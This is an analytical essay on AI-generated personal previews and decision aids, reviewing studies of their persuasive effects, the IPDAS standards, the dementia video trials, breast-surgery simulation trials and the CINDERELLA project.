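Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether AI-made pictures or video persuade people more than text. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared complete AI-made advertisements with human-made ones. The ads differed in both pictures and words, so people's preferences don't show which mattered. In *PaperTok* (2026), viewers found AI-made videos about research more engaging than two other kinds of video, but this doesn't show that they were more persuasive, or how they compare with text.

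*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites recent large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages in general. In its own experiments, AI persuaded people more effectively than expert humans did in typed conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, though the effects faded considerably within months. The AI was arguing a case, which a talking preview could also do, whatever face it had. Pictures can still matter in particular cases. For example, AI images of car-free streets raised support for a transport policy.

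Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a preview, although it used only text. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 American parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some read a neutral report. Others read letters written by an AI model in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, or of their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

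Both kinds of letter made parents feel more for people living in 2050. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letter from their own child worked no better than the stranger's. Parents who read a letter also rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's.

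This is the opposite of what Carroll found. The letters described both futures, so they may have made the bad one easier to imagine too, or a glowing letter from 2050 may have seemed too good to be true. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the finding on likelihood. They also counted only parents who had opened both scenarios, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read. Parents found the future no more vivid after the letters than after the report, which makes this a weak test of the effect of vividness.

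Telling people that a message came from an AI may do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this by giving people identical policy arguments that were attributed to an AI model, attributed to a human expert, or left unlabelled. Yet 36% of the audience in *PaperTok* said that learning of the AI's role had worsened their opinion of the videos, so people may trust a message less and still be persuaded by it.

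### From cable television to a personalised preview

The findings on how likely people judge an outcome to be probably apply best to AI previews, because they depend only on how easily the outcome comes to mind. A preview makes an outcome easier to picture than an instruction to imagine it does and, like the cable script, puts the viewer at the centre. The climate letters suggest that a polished story can also make readers doubt it.

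The size of the effect on choices is harder to predict. Cable was cheap and easy to cancel. People considering surgery or a change of career usually take longer, ask others and have more to lose, so a seven-minute conversation should influence them less. But someone who orders a preview of her own future is likely to pay close attention to it. Ceylan and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 among members of the general public who took part in person, but no reliable effect among people recruited online, who they suspect did not try hard to imagine anything.

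Even a small average effect could matter for people who seek out previews, because many of them are undecided. An effect of 0.19 standard deviations would raise the chance of choosing an option from 5% to only about 7% for someone unlikely to choose it, but from 50% to about 59% for someone evenly torn.

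## Videos of advanced dementia and the standards for patient decision aids

In most experiments on imagining holidays, cars or snacks, a vivid picture had a modest effect. *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial in which a video had a much larger effect on a far more serious choice, how much medical treatment to have in the last stage of dementia. The video was real footage of a stranger, but like an AI preview, it showed viewers a specific future that might be theirs.

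### Two minutes of video

The researchers recruited 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read each of them a description of advanced dementia, an incurable illness in which people can no longer communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. A computer had randomly assigned 106 of them to hear only this description. The other 94 then watched a two-minute video of a woman with the disease. She doesn't respond to attempts at conversation, is pushed in a wheelchair and is fed puréed food. The soundtrack is the same description.

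Participants then said what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Life-prolonging care meant every treatment a hospital could offer, including resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care included hospital admission and antibiotics, but not resuscitation or intensive care. Comfort care meant relieving symptoms only, and avoiding hospital unless comfort required it.

| Choice | Description only | Description and video |
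|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 68 (64%) | 81 (86%) |
| Limited care | 20 (19%) | 8 (9%) |
| Life-prolonging care | 15 (14%) | 4 (4%) |
| Uncertain | 3 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

The rise from 64% to 86% is equivalent to about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly as large as the effect in the cable television experiment.

Participants also answered five true-or-false questions about the disease. After the session, those who had seen the video got 4.5 right on average, and those who had only heard the description got 3.8. Six weeks later, the researchers reached 89% of each group by telephone and asked again about their care preferences. In the description-only group, 27 of 94 people (29%) had changed their minds, compared with 5 of 84 (6%) in the video group.

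### Informed or steered?

Volandes and colleagues conclude that the video improved people's decisions. They argue that advanced dementia is hard to imagine from words, and that people who watched the video knew more about the disease and kept to their choices.

But they also acknowledge that a video can favour a particular perspective, and that theirs showed only one patient, a white woman. Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?*, cite the same trial as evidence that narratives can change people's treatment preferences. This concerns them because decision aids are supposed to be unbiased.

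The video showed the condition that the patient would be in whichever care she chose. It showed none of the treatments, so it can't have made any of them seem more likely to work. If it changed people's choices, it probably did so by changing how much they valued staying alive in that condition. The video may have corrected a serious mistake for someone who had thought of dementia as forgetfulness. But two minutes of footage leave a lot out, such as whether the woman enjoys music or being warm. Asking people who have lived the outcome worked well for speed dates, but people with advanced dementia can't describe what it is like.

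The knowledge scores don't show whether the video informed viewers or persuaded them. The questions were whether advanced dementia is curable and whether patients can communicate, recognise their family, walk and feed themselves. The bleaker answer was always correct, so anyone left with a grimmer impression of the disease would have scored higher. No question covered what resuscitation or antibiotics could do for such a patient. The video group had also heard the description twice.

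The six-week results show that the video group's choices did not come from a passing mood, but a disturbing scene can stay with someone for six weeks whether or not it is representative. The researcher who filmed and edited the video also made all the follow-up calls, knowing which group each person had been in. Volandes and colleagues list this lack of blinding as a limitation.

A better measure is whether people's choices fit their values. Suppose researchers ran the trial in two towns, with 100 people in each group, and first asked everyone whether comfort or a longer life mattered more to them. In both towns, 64 people in the group without the video chose comfort care, compared with 86 in the group that watched it.

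| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People who put comfort first | 90 | 60 |
| … who choose comfort care without the video | 58 | 44 |
| … who choose comfort care with the video | 85 | 56 |
| People who put a longer life first | 10 | 40 |
| … who choose comfort care without the video | 6 | 20 |
| … who choose comfort care with the video | 1 | 30 |
| **Choices that fit values, without the video** | **62** | **64** |
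| **Choices that fit values, with the video** | **94** | **66** |

The video helped nearly everyone in town A choose the care that suited them, but in town B it led ten more people who wanted a longer life to give up treatment that might have prolonged their lives. Volandes and colleagues did not ask participants about their values separately from their choice of care, so we can't tell whether the video's effect in Boston was more like its effect in town A or town B.

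Even this measure is imperfect, because seeing the disease might give someone a good reason to change her values. Researchers could also film several equally typical patients and show each film to a different group. If people's choices depended heavily on which patient they saw, whoever selected the patient would be steering them.

Later trials have not fully separated the two explanations either. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* describes a 2016 trial with 246 hospital patients who had advanced heart failure. Of those who received a six-minute video and a checklist, 68% declined resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who heard only a description. The video group also had higher knowledge scores.

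A 2017 trial by Laura Hanson and others came closer to measuring whether care fitted people's wishes. According to *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia*, it involved 302 nursing home residents with advanced dementia and the relatives who made decisions for them. Some of the relatives watched an 18-minute video and then had a structured meeting with the care team. By nine months, or the resident's death, 88.4% of these relatives felt they and the clinicians had the same goals, compared with 71.2% of the other relatives. However, the meeting alone may explain the difference, and relatives and clinicians can agree on a plan the resident would not have wanted.

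The videos' content has also changed. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* describes a wider library of dementia videos, some of which explain the possible goals of care and the treatments that go with each.

### What the standards require

Developers of patient decision aids worried about slanted presentation well before AI could generate pictures. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* reports that academic institutions had developed about 15 aids by 1999, and that there were more than 500 a few years later, many from commercial or non-profit organisations. Some cited no evidence, and others presented it in a biased way. In 2003, at a conference in Swansea, researchers founded the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration to agree on quality criteria. More than 100 researchers,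 clinicians, patients and policymakers helped choose the first set. They considered twelve areas and left out only patient stories, because the evidence on them conflicted.

*Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the standards, which followed two rounds of voting by 202 people from 26 countries. Seven qualifying criteria define what counts as a patient decision aid. Ten essential criteria (previously "certifying criteria") guard against biased decisions, and three of these apply only to screening tests. Fifty-four enhancing criteria (previously "quality criteria") are desirable but optional.

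Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) list the criteria in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*. The table gives the main requirements for a decision about treatment.

| Subject | Qualifying | Essential | Enhancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | List the options, including doing nothing where relevant, with their benefits and harms | Present benefits and harms neutrally and completely | Allow side-by-side comparison; show that undecided patients found the aid balanced |
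| Probabilities | – | – | Give the chances of each outcome if reliable estimates exist, and say how uncertain they are |
| Values | Ask patients which benefits and harms matter most to them, or describe what the consequences are like to experience | – | Use an explicit method for clarifying values |
| Sources | – | Use the best available evidence, with full citations, a date and an update policy | Describe how developers found the evidence and how good it is |
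| Funding | – | State clearly who paid for the aid's development | Take no money from anyone who stands to gain or lose by patients' choices |

None of the qualifying or essential criteria explicitly requires a probability. The previous version's certifying criteria included a description of the uncertainty around probabilities, but the voters made this optional. The essential criterion on funding requires only disclosure, so a company that makes hip implants could pay for an aid about hip replacement if the aid said so clearly.

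Developers can meet these standards, but many aids fall short. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* describes an aid that met all 14 qualifying and essential criteria for treatment decisions. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* scored 51 aids on the seven essential criteria that apply to treatments, and 24 met all seven. Almost all of the 51 (96%) met the criterion for balance, but only 76% stated their funding and 67% had an update policy.

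### What decision aids achieve

The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) combined 209 trials, which covered 71 different decisions and included 107,698 participants. Each trial compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. The dementia video's advantage of 0.7 points out of 5 equals 14 points out of 100, so on knowledge alone the video looks like a typical decision aid.

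The reviewers also found that people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 of every 100 patients made such a choice with usual care, about 70 would with an aid. This is the measure that could distinguish the two invented towns, but only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the result. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

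Many trials also measure decisional conflict with a questionnaire on how uncertain, uninformed or unclear about their values people feel when facing a choice. Decision aids lowered the score for feeling uninformed by about 10 points out of 100 and the score for feeling unclear about values by about 8.

Decisional conflict measures how people feel about a decision, and a misleading message can also improve those feelings. The woman in the earlier example who was thinking of leaving her job would probably have felt about equally sure before and after her preview, since the options were six points apart both times, even though the preview had distorted the chances. A persuasive salesperson who makes one option seem obviously right will lower a customer's decisional conflict, while a good aid may raise a patient's by telling her about a serious drawback of the treatment she had been happy to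 choose. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the person also knows the facts and has the chances roughly right.

Regret has a similar problem as a measure of whether aids help. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in regret between people who used aids and people who received usual care. The aids may not have improved how people felt about their decisions in the long run, or regret may be a poor guide to the quality of a decision, because people tend to make the best of a disappointment and may feel little regret even about a poor choice.

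### Patients' stories

Some decision aids include stories from patients, the nearest thing in medicine to hearing from a future self. In 2001 Peter Ubel, Christopher Jepson and Jonathan Baron published an experiment on whether such stories overwhelm statistics. They asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia to imagine having angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Participants read that bypass surgery helped 75% of patients and that angioplasty, in which doctors widen an artery with a small balloon, helped 50%. They also read short testimonials from invented patients.

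In the first study, everyone read about one success and one failure with angioplasty. Some also read about three successes and one failure with bypass surgery, a ratio that matched the statistics, and 44% of them chose surgery. Others read about one success and one failure with surgery, and 30% of them chose it, although the statistics were the same.

In the first study, the group that chose surgery more often had read a more favourable mix of stories about it, but also more stories. In the second study, everyone read four stories about each treatment. Of those who read about three successes and one failure with surgery, 37% chose it, compared with 34% of those who read about two of each, and the difference was not reliable. The number of stories may therefore have mattered in the first study as well as the mix.

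The second study also included people who read no stories, and 58% of them chose surgery. Stories that matched the statistics exactly had thus moved many people away from the treatment with the higher success rate, which shows that a proportionate mix of stories is not neutral. The stories did not necessarily mislead them. A bypass is a major operation, and reading about individual patients may have made people think harder about what it would involve.

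Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Ubel later tested a remedy using the same kind of choice. When they showed the success rates as pictographs, grids of small figures with the successes marked, the mix of testimonials had much less influence. But their participants read about strangers, so the remedy may be weaker against a preview that shows the viewer's own face.

When Shaffer and colleagues updated the evidence for IPDAS, they found 170 newer articles on stories, but only 44 were about decision aids or patients' decisions. In some studies, people learned more from stories than from plain information, or changed their behaviour after reading them, while in others the stories had no effect. For example, *The Effect of Testimonials in Patient Decision Aids* describes a trial in which 200 women imagined having early breast cancer and watched a DVD about the treatments, with or without testimonials.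 Shaffer and colleagues report that the testimonials did not change which treatment the women preferred.

In an experiment on home births, one-sided comments on social media changed readers' attitudes, particularly when the comments included personal stories, but a mixture of views did not. In another study, people gave a story about vaccination the same weight whether it came from an anti-vaccination website or a neutral news site.

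Shaffer and colleagues also cite a review that found more decisional conflict after computer-based aids with patient stories than after those without. The aids differed in other ways too, so the stories may not have been the cause. If they were, it is unclear whether they confused people or made them take the choice more seriously.

The team concluded that developers should not have to include stories in decision aids. They suggested that the type of story matters. An outcome story is about how things turned out, an experience story is about what a treatment or illness is like, and a process story is about how someone made the decision. They consider persuasive outcome stories a poor fit for an aid when no option is medically better, and see more promise in the other two types. In one experiment, process stories led people to spend longer looking for information. In another, experience stories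 reduced errors in predicting feelings when the researchers targeted them at those errors, but representative stories did not help.

A talking future self mostly tells an outcome story, for example that she became a doctor and is content. She could instead describe an ordinary night shift, or how she weighed medicine against engineering. Either would suit a decision aid better, but the software would still have invented it. According to research that Shaffer and colleagues review, people become more absorbed in a story if they identify with the character, can picture the plot and find it lifelike. An avatar with the viewer's face and voice is well suited to all three.

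### Applying the criteria to an AI preview

IPDAS covers health decisions, but most of its criteria make sense for other choices too. The table applies the 14 qualifying and essential criteria for treatment decisions to the student's preview of herself as a contented doctor, taking "condition" to mean her present situation.

| Criterion | The student's preview |
|---|---|
| *Qualifying* | |
| Describes the condition | Not on its own, but easy to add |
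| States the decision | Not on its own, but easy to add |
| Identifies the target audience | Easy to add |
| Lists the options, including no change | Fails, because it shows one career |
| Describes benefits | Passes |
| Describes harms | Fails, because it shows a life that went well |
| Asks about values or describes the experience | Passes, but with an invented experience |
| *Essential* | |
| Uses the best available evidence | Fails, because it is based mainly on her hopes |
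| Describes how users helped develop it | Carries over unchanged |
| Presents benefits and harms in a balanced way | Fails |
| States who paid for it | Carries over unchanged |
| Cites its evidence | Fails, because there is none to cite |
| Gives a date | Carries over, ideally with the software version |
| States an update policy | Carries over, but a supplier may change the model |

A designer could easily fix some of the failures by generating a future for each option, including staying put, and showing the drawbacks of each. Balance would still be difficult. Paragraphs about benefits and harms can be matched for length and plainness, but it is hard to say when a video of a happy clinic and a video of a failed exam are equally vivid. No IPDAS criterion directly covers how emotionally engaging the material on each option is.

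The failure on evidence is more serious, because no survey will supply every detail that a video has to show. A developer could still base the night shift on surveys of doctors and tell the viewer which details came from data and which the model made up.

The preview meets the criterion on values too easily. An aid can satisfy it by describing what the consequences of an option are like, without asking the patient what she cares about. A reviewer who checks only for a description would pass an invented one as well as one from real patients.

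Funding disclosure is especially useful for previews. A student who knows that a medical school paid for a glowing preview of her future has a reason to be wary of it. The disclosure would be more useful if it also included the instructions given to the software, since an instruction to be positive affects the result regardless of who pays.

### Tools that write something different for each person

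Reviewers who score a leaflet read the same text as patients. A generated preview differs for each viewer, and a conversation also depends on what the viewer asks, so reviewers can only see examples. Suppose that 2% of a system's previews are badly one-sided. A reviewer who looks at 20 previews has a 67% chance (0.98 to the twentieth power) of seeing none of these, while about 200 of the next 10,000 users would get one. Tests with undecided patients, which IPDAS lists among its enhancing criteria, also cover only a sample of previews. IPDAS 5.0 allows some personalisation, since another enhancing criterion is that aids with personalised risk estimates should report where the evidence comes from. An aid can do this for a number calculated from a patient's age, but a generated life story has no equivalent source to report.

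Pittet, Delvallée and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management*, noting that the criteria were developed mainly for static formats. In October 2025 they gave five free chatbots a one-line request for a decision aid about endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. They used the older IPDAS criteria to score the results and five aids made by health experts.

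All five chatbots described the disease, stated the decision and listed the options. Four of them gave the advantages and disadvantages in comparable detail, while only three of the experts' aids did. But none of the chatbots' aids gave a date, named a funding source or indicated how uncertain the outcomes were, and only one cited evidence. Only one of the experts' aids cited sources for its clinical content, and only two disclosed their funding. The chatbots are now old, and even they might have produced better aids in response to a more detailed request.

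None of the chatbots described what it would be like to live with the consequences of a treatment, although two of the experts' aids did. Pittet and colleagues think this limitation is inherent because a language model has no lived experience. Previews appear to show what living with the consequences is like, but they often omit the alternatives and drawbacks that a chatbot can easily list. A developer could combine chatbots and previews, but the accounts of experience would still need to come from real patients.

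Other recent tools use AI to select the options. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes software that produces at most two drug treatment plans from a young patient's preferences and medical data. This could save a family from reading about a dozen drugs, but the software rules out most of the alternatives before the family starts to weigh them. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* proposes using language models to simplify health information and help people reflect on their values, but notes that there is little evidence on how to do this fairly. Conversational software is better suited than a leaflet to helping with values because it can ask a patient why she wants something. However, it can also ask leading questions, which a reviewer of the written material would not see.

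A preview might also work as one part of a larger aid. *Elective orthognathic surgery* proposes an aid for jaw surgery based on IPDAS. Patients would see a simulation of their face after the operation, charts of the risk of complications, and a table comparing surgery with orthodontic treatment and with no treatment. Nobody has yet validated the design. A trial would need to check whether patients still remember the risks after seeing the simulation.

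## Simulated appearance after breast and cosmetic surgery

Surgical previews are easier to check than most because researchers can compare the picture with the patient a year after the operation. Surgeons use them with very different motives in cancer care, where a preview helps a patient prepare for an operation she needs or choose between operations, and in cosmetic clinics, where it shows a healthy person what she could buy.

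### An average result on the patient's own body

Breast-conserving surgery removes a tumour and leaves the rest of the breast. Together with the radiotherapy that usually follows, it can change the shape of the breast and the position of the nipple. Surgeons ordinarily just describe these changes beforehand. *Three-dimensional simulation of aesthetic outcome from breast-conserving surgery* (Godden, Micha and colleagues, 2021) tested two alternatives with 117 women awaiting the operation at the Royal Marsden, an English cancer hospital.

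All the women heard a standard description of the likely changes. One group heard only this. A second group also looked at photographs of other women after similar treatment, and a third saw a three-dimensional simulation on an image of their own body. Each woman then went into a private room and marked on a line how confident she was that she knew how her breasts were likely to look after treatment.

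| Preparation | Women analysed | Median confidence, out of 10 | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 41 | 5.2 | 2.6 to 7.8 |
| Description and photographs | 39 | 8.0 | 5.7 to 8.7 |
| Description and simulation | 36 | 8.9 | 8.2 to 9.5 |

For the simulation, six cameras photographed the woman at the same time and a computer combined the pictures into a three-dimensional image. An investigator then used software designed for cosmetic breast lifts to shorten the distance from the nipple to the notch at the top of the breastbone by 5%, move the nipple outwards and add a standard scar around it. The researchers based these changes on the average difference in a series of 200 earlier patients, excluding the 65 with the best and worst results.

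The investigators entered no information about each woman's tumour or planned operation, so women with tumours near the armpit saw the same kind of change as women with tumours near the breastbone. The third of the women who were having a more complex operation that reshapes the breast also saw the same kind of change.

The photographs contained more information about treatment than the simulation did, because the researchers had matched them to each woman by age, body mass index, breast volume and tumour location. The simulation was individual only in showing the woman's body before surgery, which she could already see. Confidence was therefore highest in the group whose pictures were least related to their own treatment.

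Some of the extra confidence may still have been justified. An average is a sensible guess when nothing else is known about a patient, and seeing it on her own body saves her from working out how another woman's scar would look on her. Patients had told the researchers that photographs of others didn't always help them picture their own results and could feel awkward to view.

It is harder to explain why an average would make women surer than a set of matched results from real patients would. The 65 patients left out were almost a third of the series. If the women in the trial were similar, about a third of them would get a result clearly better or worse than the kind they had seen.

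The advantage over photographs was also small. Before the trial, the researchers decided that a difference of 1.5 points would matter clinically, but the two medians differed by only 0.9. The women who saw photographs were older, averaging 64 compared with 55 in the simulation group, which may have affected their answers. The women could also tell which group they were in, and some may have felt more confident simply because they had seen the new technology.

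Before showing the simulation, the investigators stressed that it was based on average changes and that the woman's own result might be better or worse. This warning was important because most people would take a picture of their own body after surgery as a prediction. But the median of 8.9 came after the warning. Either the women understood it and were confident only about their rough appearance, or the picture influenced them more than the warning did. To find out, the researchers could have shown each woman a range of results and asked which ones would surprise her.

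These women were already planning to have breast-conserving surgery, so the trial tests whether a preview prepares people well, not whether it steers their choice of operation.

### One year later

A preview that made women too hopeful should leave them more disappointed later. In *Preoperative three-dimensional simulation of the breast appearance after wide local excision*, Godden, Micha and colleagues (2024) followed up with 78 of the 106 women who were still eligible after a year. They asked the women how well the information they had received before surgery reflected how their breasts now looked. The three groups did not differ reliably in their answers (p = 0.40), their satisfaction with their breasts (p = 0.70) or their psychosocial wellbeing (p = 0.81). The researchers concluded that the simulation does not set unrealistic expectations.

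The result counts against a large effect. If the simulation had led many women to expect a much better outcome than they got, the women who saw it should have been noticeably less satisfied, and they weren't.

The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. If the 78 women were split evenly, each group had 26. With groups of that size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is roughly 1.6 points out of 10 by the researchers' estimate of how much answers vary. It would miss a difference half as large about 70% of the time.

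About a quarter of the eligible women did not come back, and those who were more disappointed may have been more likely to stay away. Those who returned were comparing their bodies with a year-old memory of a picture or a conversation, and that memory may have shifted towards how they now looked. People also tend to make the best of a disappointment, so satisfaction can recover even when expectations were wrong.

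The follow-up raises a second doubt about the simulation. Before surgery, women who had seen it were much more confident that they knew how they would look than women who had only heard a description. Afterwards, they did not find that the information had matched reality any better. The description may have been accurate and the women who heard it too unsure, in which case the simulation gave the others justified confidence. Or the simulation may have made women more confident without making them better informed. Godden and colleagues planned to compare the simulations with three-dimensional images taken a year after surgery, which would help to decide between these explanations.

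### Finding a similar patient

CINDERELLA, a project funded by the European Union, uses AI to tailor the picture more closely to the patient. Maria João Cardoso, the surgeon who leads it, explains the motive in OncoDaily's *CINDERELLA*. She says that surgeons at conferences celebrate selected cases with beautiful results, while up to 30% of women live with a poor cosmetic result after treatment, and that many patients have never seen what a good or a poor result looks like.

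The project developed two ways to show a patient a possible result. Matching searches a collection of photographs for an earlier patient who resembles the new one and shows how that woman looked after surgery. Morphing alters a photograph of the new patient.

*Deep Aesthetic Assessment and Retrieval of Breast Cancer Treatment Outcomes* (Silva, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of matching. The researchers had 143 photographs of women after breast-conserving treatment, and an experienced surgeon had graded each result as excellent, good, fair or poor. A neural network first learned to locate the nipples, the lower edge of each breast and the notch at the top of the breastbone. It used these points to calculate four measures of asymmetry, such as the difference in height between the nipples. It then learned to separate excellent and good results from fair and poor ones.

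To classify a photograph, the network reduces it to a list of numbers. Photographs with similar lists are similar in the features the network uses for grading, so the software can retrieve the three earlier photographs with the lists closest to a new one's. When tested on the fifth of the photographs kept back from training, the network sorted 86% correctly into the two classes. Every photograph it retrieved had the same grade as the new one or a neighbouring grade. That is a lenient test, because if the four grades were equally common, a photograph picked at random would pass about 63% of the time.

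Every photograph in the 2022 experiment was taken after surgery. The network could find women whose results looked alike, but a patient deciding on treatment has no result yet. To help her, software would have to find women who looked like her before surgery, had a similar tumour and received the treatment she is considering. Their results would also have to resemble her eventual result. The experiment tested neither requirement.

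In *Evaluating the ability of an artificial-intelligence cloud-based platform designed to provide information*, Kaidar-Person, Antunes and colleagues (2023) write that the CINDERELLA trial's system matches a new patient's photograph and body measurements with a similar case in the project's collection. They add that results can differ greatly between women who have the same treatment, because of smoking, weight, tumour location and the surgeon's skill. A matched case is a weaker guide to the new patient's result when the match leaves out more of these factors.

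### Redrawing the patient's body

Montenegro, Cardoso and Cardoso (2025), in *An inpainting approach to manipulate asymmetry in pre-operative breast images*, explain how the project's morphing works. Most collections do not contain paired photographs of the same woman before and after surgery. The obvious training method would need thousands of these pairs, so the researchers found a way to train the software without them.

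To train the network, researchers cover one breast in a photograph with a blank patch, then mark the patch with a small square where the nipple was and a horizontal line at the lowest point of the breast. The network has to fill in the patch to match the original photograph. Most of the training photographs show women after surgery, whose two breasts often differ in shape, so the network learns to rely on the square and the line. Anyone can then move these marks, and the network will draw a breast that fits their new positions.

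For a new patient, the software takes the positions from an earlier patient who had the same operation. Let y be the height of the lowest point of a breast in the photograph, and let a prime mark the earlier patient. The new position for the treated breast is

y(treated) = y(other) × y′(treated) / y′(other)

If the earlier patient's treated breast reaches its lowest point at position 380 and her other breast at 400, the ratio is 0.95. A new patient whose other breast is at 420 will see the treated one redrawn at 399. A similar calculation places the nipple.

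The result looks more natural than the output of earlier methods. One of those could not move the nipple, and another made the new patient's breasts too similar in shape to the earlier patient's. But there is no photograph of the new patient with the earlier patient's asymmetry, so the researchers can check only whether the software transferred the asymmetry faithfully and whether the picture looks real. Whether the new patient will end up with that asymmetry depends on who the earlier patient was. The marks also specify only the nipple and the lower edge of the breast, so they give the network no information about where the scar will run.

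| | Royal Marsden simulation | Matching | Morphing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body in the picture | The patient's own | Another woman's | The patient's own |
| Source of the change | An average of earlier results | One woman's real result | One woman's asymmetry, redrawn |
| Shows a result that really happened | No | Yes | No |

Looking at a matched photograph is like asking a stranger who has lived with the outcome, whereas morphing is closer to imagining it. The Royal Marsden trial suggests that patients would feel surer after seeing a morphed picture of themselves. But that picture includes only what its designers thought to transfer, while a matched photograph shows everything that happened to the other woman's breast, including the scar and changes in colour.

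### What the CINDERELLA trial can show

Kaidar-Person and colleagues planned in their protocol to show patients synthetic images of their own bodies. According to CORDIS's *Clinical Validation of an AI-based approach to improve the shared decision-making process*, a progress report on the European Commission's research site, the team developed the morphing software and validated it in the laboratory but could not add it to the app in time. The trial therefore tests real photographs of other women instead, chosen by AI and accompanied by educational material in six languages.

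Between August 2023 and May 2025, the team recruited 1,000 patients in Portugal, Italy, Germany, Poland and Israel. All were due to have either breast-conserving surgery or a mastectomy with reconstruction. The team randomly assigned each woman to use the app or receive the usual information. The trial excluded women having a mastectomy without reconstruction, so it can't show how the app would affect someone considering that option.

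An attractive feature of the app is that it also shows poor results. In *Cinderella Project Involves Patients in Predicting Aesthetic Outcomes of Breast Cancer Surgery*, Cardoso writes that patients see the possible downsides as well as the best case, and that this can be uncomfortable. The trial's registry entry, *Comparing Decision on Aesthetics After Breast Cancer Locoregional Treatment* (2022), describes patients viewing the expected outcome "from excellent to poor". The protocol, however, describes only a picture of one similar case with its grade.

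A range of pictures can serve as a forecast only if it reflects how common each result is. Suppose that among 100 similar earlier patients, the result was excellent for 15, good for 50, fair for 25 and poor for 10. A single matched photograph would probably show a good result and leave out the poor ones. One photograph for each grade would make a poor result look as common as a good one. Twenty photographs in the right proportions (three excellent, ten good, five fair and two poor) would work as a rough forecast, although the experiments on angina patients' stories suggest that even a proportionate set of cases can change what people choose.

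The main outcome is whether women's expectations before treatment agree with their own assessment of the result 12 months afterwards. The researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of women whose two grades agree and p_e is the share expected to agree by chance. If 70% agree and 50% would agree by chance, κ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The trial uses a weighted version that treats a small disagreement, such as good instead of excellent, as less serious than a large one.

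Kappa (κ) is a demanding measure for a preview. If every woman saw the same average result and therefore expected the grade "good", the observed agreement would equal the agreement expected by chance, and κ would be zero no matter how many results turned out to be good. An app can raise κ only by helping women predict whether their own results will be better or worse than other women's, which the Royal Marsden simulation was not designed to do.

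However, a woman who expects a good result because of the app may later be more inclined to call her result good, just as the women in the speed-dating experiment may have enjoyed a date more after seeing a stranger's high score. Her two grades would then agree even if the app had predicted nothing.

The second main outcome could help with this, but the trial's protocol and registry entry define it differently. In the protocol, the researchers compare the AI's grade from before treatment with the woman's own grade afterwards, which tests the prediction. In the March 2024 version of the registry entry, they compare the woman's grade after treatment with a computer's assessment of her appearance at that point, which tests only whether women and software judge the same result alike. It would be most informative to compare the grade predicted before surgery with one given afterwards by surgeons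 who had not seen the prediction.

Neither outcome measures whether women chose the operation that suited them. Under the protocol, the team will record which operations each woman was offered and which one she picked, so it can see whether the app shifted choices. As with the dementia video, a shift alone would not show whether women had become better informed. *Challenges In Evaluating An Artificial Intelligence-Based Healthcare Application* (Borsoi, Ciani and colleagues, 2025) describes further plans to assess the app's costs, usability and environmental impact.

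The CINDERELLA trial has no published results as of early December 2026. The last patients joined in May 2025 and still had to finish treatment and a year of follow-up. *More information, better decisions* (February 2026), published by INESC TEC, the Portuguese institute that developed the AI models, described the project as approaching its final stage. Results could be announced at the San Antonio Breast Cancer Symposium, which has scheduled a session on AI in breast cancer for 9 December, but that day's programme does not mention CINDERELLA by name.

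### When the clinic sells the operation

A cancer patient who dislikes her preview will usually still have some form of treatment, but someone considering cosmetic nose surgery can decide against it, and the surgeon who shows her the preview earns nothing if she does.

Simulation is already routine in cosmetic surgery. Godden and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of responding American facial plastic surgeons used it in consultations about nose surgery. They also cite a study in which 70% of nose surgery patients said they would decline the operation if they could not see a simulation first. Patients may have good reason to insist, because a request for a "smaller" nose is vague, and a picture lets the surgeon and the patient discover that they mean different things. But if so many patients would decline surgery without a simulation, a clinic's income could depend heavily on the picture.

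Unlike the other previews discussed so far, a cosmetic preview is made by someone who has some control over whether it comes true. According to the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Patients Opt for 3D Simulation for Breast Augmentation*, surgeon and patient can adjust the cup size and implant volume on the screen while they plan the operation. The image is then partly a plan, and a good one if the surgeon can carry it out. The nose surgery researchers whom Godden and colleagues cite concluded that it takes an experienced surgeon to turn the simulation into something achievable.

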